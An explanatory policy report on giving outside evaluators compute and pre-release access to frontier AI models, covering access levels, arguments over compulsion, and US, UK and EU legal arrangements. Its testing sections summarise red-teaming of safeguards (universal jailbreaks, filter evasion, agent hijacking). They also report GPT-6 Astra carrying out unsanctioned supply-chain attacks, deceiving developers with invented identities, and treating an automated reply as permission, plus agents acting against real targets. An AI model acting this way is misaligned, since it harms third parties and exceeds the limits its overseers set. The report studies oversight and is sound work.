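# Guaranteed outside access to frontier computing power and to AI models before release

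## What outside parties need and who controls it

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A handful of companies train such models, using more computing power than almost anyone else can afford, and each company decides who may examine a model before its release. Guaranteed outside access would take part of that decision away from them. A law, contract or other binding arrangement would give outsiders, such as researchers, auditors, evaluators and public bodies, a share of the computing power, access to the models before release, or both.

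Access to computing power does not bring access to unreleased models, though the two are easy to confuse because the same companies control both. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed academic AI researchers about their equipment. One Swiss respondent was looking forward to a national pool of chips, which turned out to contain 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard chip for training AI. That is a lot by university standards, but it would not let Swiss researchers query a model that OpenAI had not released, because the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, and which in effect are the model) stay on servers the developer controls. The researchers could use the chips to train smaller models of their own, or to study open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

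An auditor with early access to a model also needs enough computing power to test it. If a model succeeds at a task about half the time, measuring its success rate to within five percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 385 attempts, and measuring it to within one point takes about 9,600. This is expensive if each attempt involves an AI agent working for hours to break into a simulated network. When the model runs on the developer's machines, the developer also decides how much computing power the auditor can use. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that usage caps may prevent testers who have only the commercial product from getting statistically significant results. Even the British government's AI Security Institute, which has a lot of computing power for an outside tester, has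 built a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough, so that it can spend the remaining budget where uncertainty is still high.

### The gap in computing power

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), five frontier developers were each using the equivalent of roughly 600,000 to 1.7 million H100s in December 2025. OpenAI probably had the most, at 1.74 million, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI used about half of its computing power that year for research and training, and the rest to serve customers.

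The typical academic in the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues could use four chips for days at a time. Of the 50 respondents, 85% had no budget for renting chips in the cloud, and 41% worked with a cluster that could not spread one job over several machines. The survey is small, spread by word of mouth and social media, and dates from April 2024. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research*, still rely on its two headline numbers, which suggests how little evidence there is on academic computing.

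Khandelwal and colleagues calculated that four H100s could train Pythia-1B, a small language model, in eight days, or 768 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip used for one hour). The half of OpenAI's fleet used for research and training could, on paper, do the same work in a little over three seconds. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets a whole company's chips against one person's allotment, but no plausible adjustment for headcount would close the gap.

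Universities have fallen behind since the early 2010s. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined the quarter of 650 notable models that used the most computing power for their time. Academic labs' share of these models fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, industry teams working alone accounted for around 81%. Allen and Taufer report that industry produced nearly 90% of all notable models in 2024, and that Epoch AI could identify none from academia.

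*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides counter-evidence. It found a median of four GPUs per accepted paper and no strong link between computing power and whether the work came from a university or a company. The data are patchy: only about one paper in six gave a number of GPUs, and of the 140 papers that could be checked against their authors' own accounts, 46% had used more than they reported. A larger study of 13,921 papers on language processing, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026), did find that papers with industry authors used more powerful hardware. But even in 2025, only 11.7% of the papers that gave a count used nine GPUs or more. Most likely, ordinary published research needs only a few chips wherever it is done, and the gap between universities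 and companies appears in training frontier models and studying them thoroughly.

Chen and colleagues also found that ten times the GPU capability was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentile points in citations, which suggests that chips alone may not bring much influence. But citations are a poor measure of whether an outsider could have checked a frontier model.

The companies that build AI models do not always control the chips they use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, up from 63% early in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent nearly everything, so a rule requiring either of them to hand over chips would mostly involve chips that belong to other companies.

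### Who the outside parties are

Academics usually choose their own questions and work on them for years. They need chips, and they need continued access to a model after its developer replaces it, because otherwise nobody can repeat the experiment. Non-profit evaluators such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, test for particular dangers, often shortly before release. Commercial auditors check a company's claims and practices for a fee. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for urgently exploring other ways to pay them, because an auditor who depends on fees from the companies under audit has a reason to please them. The paper also distinguishes an evaluation, which measures some property of a system or company, from an audit, which systematically examines evidence to confirm claims or compliance with a standard.

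Two government institutes matter most here. One is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models and has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority use of public supercomputers. It started in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. It gets models before release by working with the companies that make them.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, evaluates companies' most capable models before release. NIST says the companies take part "on a voluntary basis". It now describes much the same role under another name in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

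The American body has much less funding, about US$10 million for 2026, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

### From training to release

In a hypothetical case, a developer keeps its model's weights private and sells access over the internet. The model passes through five stages, and the later an outsider gets involved, the less can still be changed.

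| Stage | Where an outsider could enter | What the developer can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Testing saved versions of the half-trained model | The data, the method, whether to carry on |
| Internal testing | Working inside the company, or reading its test results | Further training, safeguards, use of the model by staff |
| Outside testing | Testing a near-final version for a fixed period | Refusals, filters, attached tools, the release date |
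| Limited preview | Testing alongside the first chosen customers | Who gets the model, and with which safeguards |
| General release | Testing the public product like any customer | Filters and updates; withdrawal, after people have used it |

Few outsiders have had access at the earliest stage in the table. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* suggests that testers step in when a model overtakes the best existing ones, even if it is still in training. Problems are easier to fix at that stage. A developer can drop a worrying batch of training data before the model has learned from it, whereas a month before launch the practical remedy is to add a filter to the finished model. Developers also use models internally before they sell them. Brundage and colleagues stress that a model can cause harm without ever reaching a customer, and a rule that applies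 only from release would miss that harm.

Most outside testing happens at the third stage, and the testing window is often short. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI's plan allows one to two weeks for its lightest round of automated tests, including checking and reporting, and several weeks for its most thorough round. Short windows can still be useful. Brundage and colleagues cite safety problems that UK AISI and CAISI found before release and that the developers then addressed.

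Developers keep adjusting a model during a long testing window, so the version outsiders test may differ from the one customers get. Earlier testing can have more influence but is less informative about the released product, so a rule that allows only one round of testing has to give up some influence or some information.

After general release, anyone can test the model, but only with its safeguards on, and these may hide what it can do without them. The product also keeps changing, and UK AISI lists web search, longer inputs and customer fine-tuning (further training on the customer's own examples) as additions that can justify a new test. If the developer had published the weights, the last row of the table would be nearly empty, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

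### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Giving a tester access settles little until someone specifies what the tester may inspect or change. The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets them out for AI.

A tester with black-box access can only query the model and read its responses. For example, she can ask for help with a cyberattack in two hundred different wordings and count how often the model complies.

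Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. For example, a tester might find that a model that refused a request was almost as likely to comply, which a count of refusals alone would not show.

White-box access lets testers see and alter any part of the model. For example, they can identify the internal signals that accompany a refusal, suppress them, and see what the model does without them.

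Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which means access to information about the model, such as its training data, its documentation and the company's own test results. They also describe a setup that lets testers run almost any operation on the model through the developer's servers but not copy the weights. This gives testers most of the benefit of white-box access and removes the simplest way to steal the model.

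Researchers use the terms "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" inconsistently, so a rule that relied on them alone would invite disputes. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a white-box technique, while Charnock and colleagues, who sort access into three levels, AL1 to AL3, count fine-tuning on the tester's own data as grey-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating incidents, "grey-box" means access to the logs and instructions of a deployed system but not to the model's internals. Access to a reduced-safeguard version, a copy with refusals or filters weakened so that testers can see what the model is able to do, still counts as black-box if testers may only query it. For many dangerous capabilities, access to that copy may matter more than access to the internals. A rule would therefore be clearer if it listed the permitted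 operations and the version of the model they apply to.

### From favour to legal duty

The last distinction is how firmly outsiders can count on access. Access is least certain when a developer grants it at will. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it kept from the public because of its potential for hacking, and the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for testing, according to News Times. Similar institutes in Canada, France, Japan and several other countries did not receive it.

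A contract is firmer because it binds the developer to the agreed terms for as long as it runs, though those terms are seldom public. Brundage and colleagues describe bespoke agreements that give developers considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. Agreements can also be renegotiated when political priorities change. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, when CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it had already renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan.

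Access can also be a condition of something the developer wants. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments make audits a requirement in their purchasing, so that a company that refuses one loses the sale. How well this works depends on how much the company wants the sale, and a company with enough other customers can decline.

Only a legal requirement applies whether or not the developer wants something in return, and what an outsider gets still depends on how it is worded. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, required developers of certain models to share test results with the federal government, as Casper and colleagues describe, but sharing results does not give outside testers access to a model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does cover access for outside evaluators, but the companies that sign it commit only to what is "appropriate".

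## Deciding whether access should be compulsory

Most outside testing of frontier models before release happens because a developer has agreed to it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for controls on powerful AI, holds that voluntary access is not enough. The case for a legal duty runs roughly as follows:

- Developers gain from favourable test results, so their own tests are not a sufficient check.
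- Outsiders find problems that a developer's staff miss.
- A developer can withdraw voluntary access, and has most reason to do so when the results would matter most.
- Therefore the law should require developers to give access.

Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. Developers' self-interest and the usefulness of outsiders are reasons for outside testing, whether voluntary or compulsory. Only the risk that developers will withdraw voluntary access is a reason to compel it. The argument also assumes that testers imposed by law would find as much as testers the company invited, which is far from obvious.

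### What developers gain from good results

A bad test result can delay a launch, put off customers or attract regulators' attention. Brundage and colleagues compare relying on a company's own tests to letting it check its own homework. They add that public information rarely shows whether anyone has softened or withheld a negative finding. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or audit AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they also have an interest in the matter.

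OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 gives some idea of how this incentive works in practice. In its safety overview, OpenAI reported that Astra was significantly less likely than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office work. UK AISI tested Astra on hacking exercises with its cyber filters off and found that it attacked forbidden targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. The tests covered different situations, so both results can be true. According to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, OpenAI left the unfavourable independent findings out of its launch announcement but described them in the longer system card, the technical document that accompanies a model.

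So OpenAI disclosed the bad news but did not advertise it. This supports the claim that developers choose which results to emphasise, but not the more serious claim that they suppress results. Requiring developers to print outside findings next to their own claims could address selective emphasis with less burden than compulsory access.

### What outside testers have found

In 2025, CAISI and UK AISI spent months attacking the safeguards of OpenAI and Anthropic with the companies' permission, a practice known as red-teaming. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how, from May, UK AISI attacked the protections against biological misuse in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. UK AISI was looking for universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that defeat the safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests.

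OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, reduced-safeguard versions of its models and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. It also turned off the system that would have banned their accounts. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of testing across three other campaigns, so a lack of testing alone does not explain these weaknesses.

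CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system was built, but it carried out its attacks on the released product. It found two new flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of other protections. It then combined them with a method of hijacking the AI agent itself, and the full attack worked about half the time.

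Both institutes also tested Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", filters designed to detect attempts at misuse. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institutes tested several versions, including on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment, and found various ways to disguise harmful requests so that the filters missed them. Anthropic doesn't report success rates or the number of weaknesses, so it is hard to judge how much the filters improved.

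UK AISI's best-known tests of 2026 focused mostly on what models can do, and less on whether safeguards stop them. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers the Anthropic model announced in April. In one set of tasks, the model had to break into a computer system and retrieve hidden text. It succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025.

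UK AISI also tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so UK AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company.

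UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test of whether Astra would stay within its instructions or repeat the behaviour seen in recent incidents, in which AI systems had attacked real targets during cyber evaluations. Other language models simulated everything Astra interacted with, so it could not harm anyone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people install) in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra also invented identities to deceive software developers.

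UK AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally carried out a full attack. It often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The main weakness of the test is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently.

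In December 2026, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a harder network, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than the researchers intended, so the results are weak evidence about whether the models could have broken in from outside.

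METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It examines the argument and the evidence for it, so its work is closer to an audit than to a test. METR published its review of the first report, on Claude Opus 4, in October 2025 and agreed that the risk was very low. The model had been on sale since May, so the review came too late to affect that release, though it could improve later reports.

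For the tests themselves, the effects on the developer were as follows.

| Test | What the developer changed | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI on OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | Engineering fixes, changes to enforcement, further training of filters | During work that ran before and through the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 |
| CAISI on ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Fixed both flaws within one business day | After release |
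| CAISI and UK AISI on Anthropic's filters, 2025 | Patches, and a redesign of the filter system | Findings came before and after deployment; Anthropic does not date each fix |
| UK AISI on Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | No change reported | Anthropic was already keeping the model from the public |
| UK AISI on GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks, 2026 | No change attributed to the test | Test before release; full results published on 28 September, after release |
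| UK AISI on GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability, 2026 | No change attributed to the test | Test on a pre-release version; results published about two weeks after release |

OpenAI strengthened its protections before releasing GPT-6 Astra, but it attributes that decision to its own investigation, which concluded that the model had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's reply that it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter cyber safeguards than the tested version had, but this does not show that the test led to the safeguards.

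The 2025 results are good evidence that outsiders find flaws insiders miss. The companies wrote the accounts, and NIST and UK AISI endorsed them, so everyone involved had a reason to present the work as a success, but companies rarely invent flaws in their own products. It is less clear how much the testing reduced the danger. OpenAI notes that UK AISI had information and conditions that real attackers would lack, and that some of the failures would have been much harder to find without them. Nobody knows whether OpenAI's own staff would have found the same flaws a month later.

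The 2026 results are weaker evidence that outside testing changes releases, perhaps because of the kind of finding. A developer can fix a hole in a filter as it would a software bug. But if a tester finds that a model is very good at hacking, the developer has to decide whether to delay it, restrict it or rely on safeguards, and outsiders cannot see how much the test counted in that decision. A legal right of access would not change this unless the law also required the developer to respond to serious findings before release.

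### How secure voluntary access is

The evidence that developers might withdraw access is mostly indirect. Testers have had less than a week with some models, and CAISI has had to renegotiate its agreements. UK AISI has had models withheld from it, which shows that even a well-funded government tester depends on companies' goodwill. None of this proves that a developer has cut off a tester because it feared the result. But a developer with that fear could limit testing less conspicuously, by offering three days instead of three weeks or providing only the version with all the safeguards on.

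OpenAI's recent conduct is some evidence to the contrary, because the company seems to have kept giving UK AISI access after at least one bad result. UK AISI published the unflattering results about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and by December it had also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

Developers might stop granting access voluntarily if it became more expensive. Cooperation has been fairly cheap so far, because the 2025 tests mainly produced lists of things to fix, which a sensible company would want anyway. If outside results began to hold up launches, each test could cost a developer weeks of revenue, and it would have more reason to keep testers out. This seems to be the best argument for making access compulsory, although it is a prediction about incentives and not something anyone has observed.

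Compulsion could also weaken the cooperation that makes voluntary testing useful. OpenAI built custom test setups in response to UK AISI's results, and Anthropic kept daily communication channels open during critical phases. A law can require a company to provide a model and its documentation, but it would be hard to make engineers volunteer that part of a filter looks weak. A company that resents the testers could send every question through its lawyers.

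A partial answer is to make a basic level of access compulsory and leave deeper cooperation voluntary. A company on good terms with its testers would carry on as before, while an uncooperative one would have to provide the minimum. That minimum would have to be useful to testers. If it gave them only the public product a few days early, they would learn little, and the company could claim that it had done what society asked.

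### Objections to compulsion

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that compulsory testing would slow American companies down against foreign rivals. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A rule that delayed a release by two weeks would use up about 7% to 12% of that lead, and a six-week delay would use up about 20% to 35%.

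These figures probably overstate the loss. Testing can overlap with the developer's own final checks, and the developer can keep training its next model in the meantime. A company that waits for outside testers may now lose customers to one that does not, and a rule that binds every developer removes that disadvantage. But Sacks's objection gets stronger as the lead shrinks, and UK AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The objection is also a good reason to give testers a firm deadline, because a queue at a government office could delay a release far longer than the test itself.

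Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that officials could use a gatekeeping power for political ends. An official who can hold up a release could demand changes to how a chatbot talks about the president, or go easier on a company that had been friendly to the government. This danger comes mainly from the power to block a release, which a duty to give access need not include. A law could let testers in for a fixed period, limit them to testing for named dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and allow the developer to release the model when the period ends.

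Without a power to delay release, testers who find something alarming could only warn people about it. Legislators who want that power would have to accept some political risk, which they could reduce by requiring published reasons for any delay and allowing a quick appeal to a court. Voluntary access is also open to political influence, as CAISI's renegotiated agreements show, and a company that depends on a government's goodwill may find informal pressure harder to challenge than a formal order.

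Another worry is leaks, since any additional tester might lose or steal a secret. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms. Unlike financial records, however, AI models can act. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that some AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations during an exercise with 122 runs. According to OpenAI, the institute had given the agents live internet access without explicitly telling them how they could use it. This is a reason to make access conditional on the tester's security, but not to leave all the testing to the companies, which have had similar accidents in their own evaluations.

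There are also too few qualified testers, so compulsory access could lead to long queues or careless work. Brundage and colleagues say that one of the most urgent problems is how to expand the auditing profession quickly without lowering its quality. They define four levels of assurance for audits. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible.

If a country had five developers that each released four major models a year, testers would face 20 models. Testing each one thoroughly for cyber risks for four weeks would take 80 team-weeks, or about two teams working all year. Biological risks would need separate teams, and several launches in the same month would require still more. This seems manageable for a government if the duty covers only the most capable models, but much less so if it covers every update. A duty could also help to train testers by guaranteeing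 them work. A sensible law would therefore start with a narrow duty and widen it as the number of testers grows.

The hardest objection to answer is that a passed test may make people feel safer than they are. In 2024 the AI Security Institute called the science "too nascent" for outside tests to certify a system as safe. Part of the difficulty is statistical. A model that fails all ten attempts at an attack could still have a true success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

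Results also go out of date. The AI Security Institute later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. The difference could be luck, since two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulated network that no model had solved before, which makes real improvement more likely. Anyone relying on the first test would probably have underestimated the model soon afterwards.

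Even a current test result may understate what a model can do. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, UK AISI stressed that the December tests show only the minimum the models can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly notes that seeing no failures in the company's own safety tests does not establish that a model is reliable.

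Compulsion could make the misunderstanding worse, because people may take a legally required test as a government seal of approval. The remedy is for testers to report what they tried, for how long and on which version, rather than whether the model passed. Brundage and colleagues also propose that findings should lapse automatically when their key assumptions no longer hold. The risk of false reassurance is therefore a good reason not to issue safety certificates, but a poor reason to keep testers out, since the public would then have to rely on the developer's word.

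### When a voluntary system is enough

Voluntary access can be enough if every frontier developer takes part. A single holdout may have the most dangerous model, and it puts pressure on its rivals to stop waiting for testers. Testers also need what they had in 2025: versions of the models with reduced safeguards, details of how the safeguards work, and enough time to report problems before release. They must be free to publish bad results without losing access. OpenAI and Anthropic have met much of this standard with UK AISI, at least some of the time.

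Several signs would suggest that the voluntary system has failed:

- A frontier developer releases a major new model without any outside test, or turns away a tester it used to admit.
- Testing windows get shorter while the models become more capable.
- A tester publishes an unfavourable result and receives less access to the next model.
- Developers repeatedly release models without a public answer to serious findings.
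- A developer's safety claims conflict with outside results, and its contract prevents the testers from saying so.

Any of these could have an innocent explanation the first time. A short testing window may result from a late change to the model, and a tester may lose access because its security was poor. A pattern across several releases, or a refusal to admit any qualified tester, would be much harder to excuse.

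Waiting for proof that voluntary access has failed is risky, because developers can release new models faster than legislatures can pass laws. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. An undecided legislature could pass the duty to provide access now but suspend it for as long as an independent body finds that developers are meeting published conditions. Developers would then have a reason to keep the voluntary system working, and the government would already have a law in place if a company shut testers out.

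## Choosing the legal basis for testing before release

A government that wants outsiders to test models before release can rely on agreements with developers, an executive order or a statute. These differ mainly in who may ask for access, what they may ask for, when they may ask, and what consequences a developer faces for refusing.

In December 2026, the American, British and European arrangements that most clearly covered unreleased models were voluntary. The binding laws mostly covered documents, or models already on sale. A bill pending in Congress, the American AI Security Act, would require developers to give unreleased models to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. The table lists the legal bases roughly from weakest to strongest.

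| Basis and status | Who may get access | To what | When | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements of 2024 and 2026; in use | CAISI | Major new models | Before and after release | No public penalty |
| UK AISI agreements; in use | UK AISI | Whatever each company agrees to provide | Often before release | No legal penalty |
| White House Accord; signed September 2026 | An auditor the company hires | The company's safety controls | By dates unrelated to any release | No legal penalty |
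| Executive Order 14409; in force | Federal agencies, if the developer offers | Models above a classified cyber threshold | Up to 30 days before trusted partners | No penalty |
| EU code of practice; in use since 2025 | Evaluators the company appoints | The model, for each major risk | Before release, with exemptions | Possible action under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53, in force; New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State officials | Safety plans and reports, but not the model | At release, at set intervals or after an incident | Fines |
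| FRONTIER Act; bill | A licensed private verifier | Records, staff and systems | Continuously, with reports at least every six months | Up to $1 million a day, and a court order |
| EU AI Act, Article 92; enforceable since August 2026 | The European Commission | The model, including source code | Mainly once the model is on the EU market | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
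| American AI Security Act; bill | The NSA | The model and details of its training and tests | Before first release and after major changes | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations |

### Voluntary agreements

In CAISI's first agreements, made in August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic promised it access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identifies two gaps in these agreements: they did not provide for telling the public about the tests, and they did not include every frontier company. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 partly filled the second gap.

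The first gap may have widened. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that the centre, now called CAISSI, has stopped publishing its assessments and has no permanent head, and that its staff have had to report informally to a White House office. This is weak evidence, because Head Topics republishes other outlets' news. However, the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the centre joined the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, in publishing advice on AI incidents in October 2026. Still, an agreement that gives a model to an agency does the public little good if the agency doesn't publish its findings.

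UK AISI has no statutory power to demand a model. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed that governments should test their models before release, and the institute has since relied on arrangements with each company. These arrangements have given it access to models as closely guarded as Mythos. But if a company stopped sending models, British ministers could only complain, bargain or ask Parliament to pass a law.

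The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, mostly covers how the companies supervise themselves. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the milestones the White House announced in December. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. None of these milestones requires a company to let anyone test a model before release, and each company picks its own auditor.

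Even so, the Accord has helped produce unusually deep access at one company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed in November to let Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire work with some of its internal systems. Depending on the project, they may see source code, training data and saved versions of models, and Apollo Research will study some unreleased OpenAI models. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the Accord.

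This is more than most statutes would give an outsider, and it took about two months to arrange. Voluntary access also lets a company offer whatever a particular study needs, without lawyers first having to agree on what a statute means by "systems". But OpenAI made the offer after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in the same week that California sued OpenAI over its safety record. It is hard to know how much of the access would continue in a year without such events.

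### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the text, which sets out a process that runs as follows:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, with advice from other agencies, develop a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyberattacks and defence.
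2. The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model that it is still developing passes that threshold.
4. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
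5. The developer and the government may then work together to choose those partners.

The order calls this a voluntary framework, and each of the last three steps depends on the developer's cooperation. The NSA director can set a threshold without any company's help, but it is hard to know whether a model exceeds the threshold without testing it. A company that avoids the process may therefore avoid the label.

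The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, which may be earlier than the public release. If a company plans to give a model to selected banks and hospitals on 1 March 2027 and to everyone else on 15 March, the government could receive it as early as 30 January, 44 days before the public. But 30 days is a maximum, so a company that handed over the model on 26 February would also comply. The order sets no minimum and does not specify how to count the days for a model that goes straight to the public.

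An earlier draft allowed 90 days. In the same example, the government's access could have started on 1 December, when the developer might still have been training the model. The longer period could have delayed a company that had already finished its work. The cut to 30 days leaves time for UK AISI's lightest round of tests, which takes one to two weeks, and perhaps for a thorough one, if the company uses most of the allowance.

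Under Section 3(c), the order cannot be read to authorize a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so an agency could not use it to make a company wait for approval. The clause does not limit Congress, which could still pass a law requiring approval or access. Another clause prevents anyone from using the order to enforce a right in court, so a tester turned away by a developer could not sue under it.

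The order is also narrow. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a biological weapon would not be a covered frontier model. A later president can revoke the order, as happened to Executive Order 14110 after less than 15 months. An executive order can bind private companies when it rests on a statute such as the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Executive Order 14110 used that law to require developers to report their test results, but Trump's order does not try to bind companies.

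#### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August 2026 to turn the order into a working framework. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* confirmed that they had finished, but the official who spoke to CBS News gave no details of the framework. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, says the tests assess offensive cyber capability and that companies may decline them.

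*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework is unclassified but unpublished, while the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework.

Classifying the benchmark is reasonable, because a public one would show foreign governments which attacks the NSA worries about, and developers could train their models to look harmless on it. These reasons don't apply to the rules about who gets access, for how long and with what protection for trade secrets. A smaller developer that never saw the draft can't easily tell what it would be volunteering for, and outsiders can't tell whether a company that says it followed the framework did anything demanding.

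The Congressional Research Service warns that coverage will be patchy if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models narrowly, or if the review is too short. It also notes that the order relies on money agencies already have. The order's main strength is involving hacking experts who can use classified information in their tests. It suits a government that trusts developers to cooperate and mostly wants to warn hospitals and power companies early, but it does little about a developer that does not want to be tested.

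### The EU's power to evaluate models

The European Union already has a compulsory power to examine models. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model to check whether its provider is complying with the Act, if the provider's documents have not settled the question. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate "systemic risks", which are serious risks from the most capable models. It can do the work itself through its AI Office or appoint independent experts.

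The Commission may ask for access through an API (the interface that lets other programs query a model) or by other technical means, and it may ask for source code. In its request, it must state the legal basis, the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing. Before asking, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its own tests and safeguards.

If the company refuses, Article 101 allows the Commission to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to €15 million if that turnover is below €500 million. The Commission can also require a company to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. These enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026.

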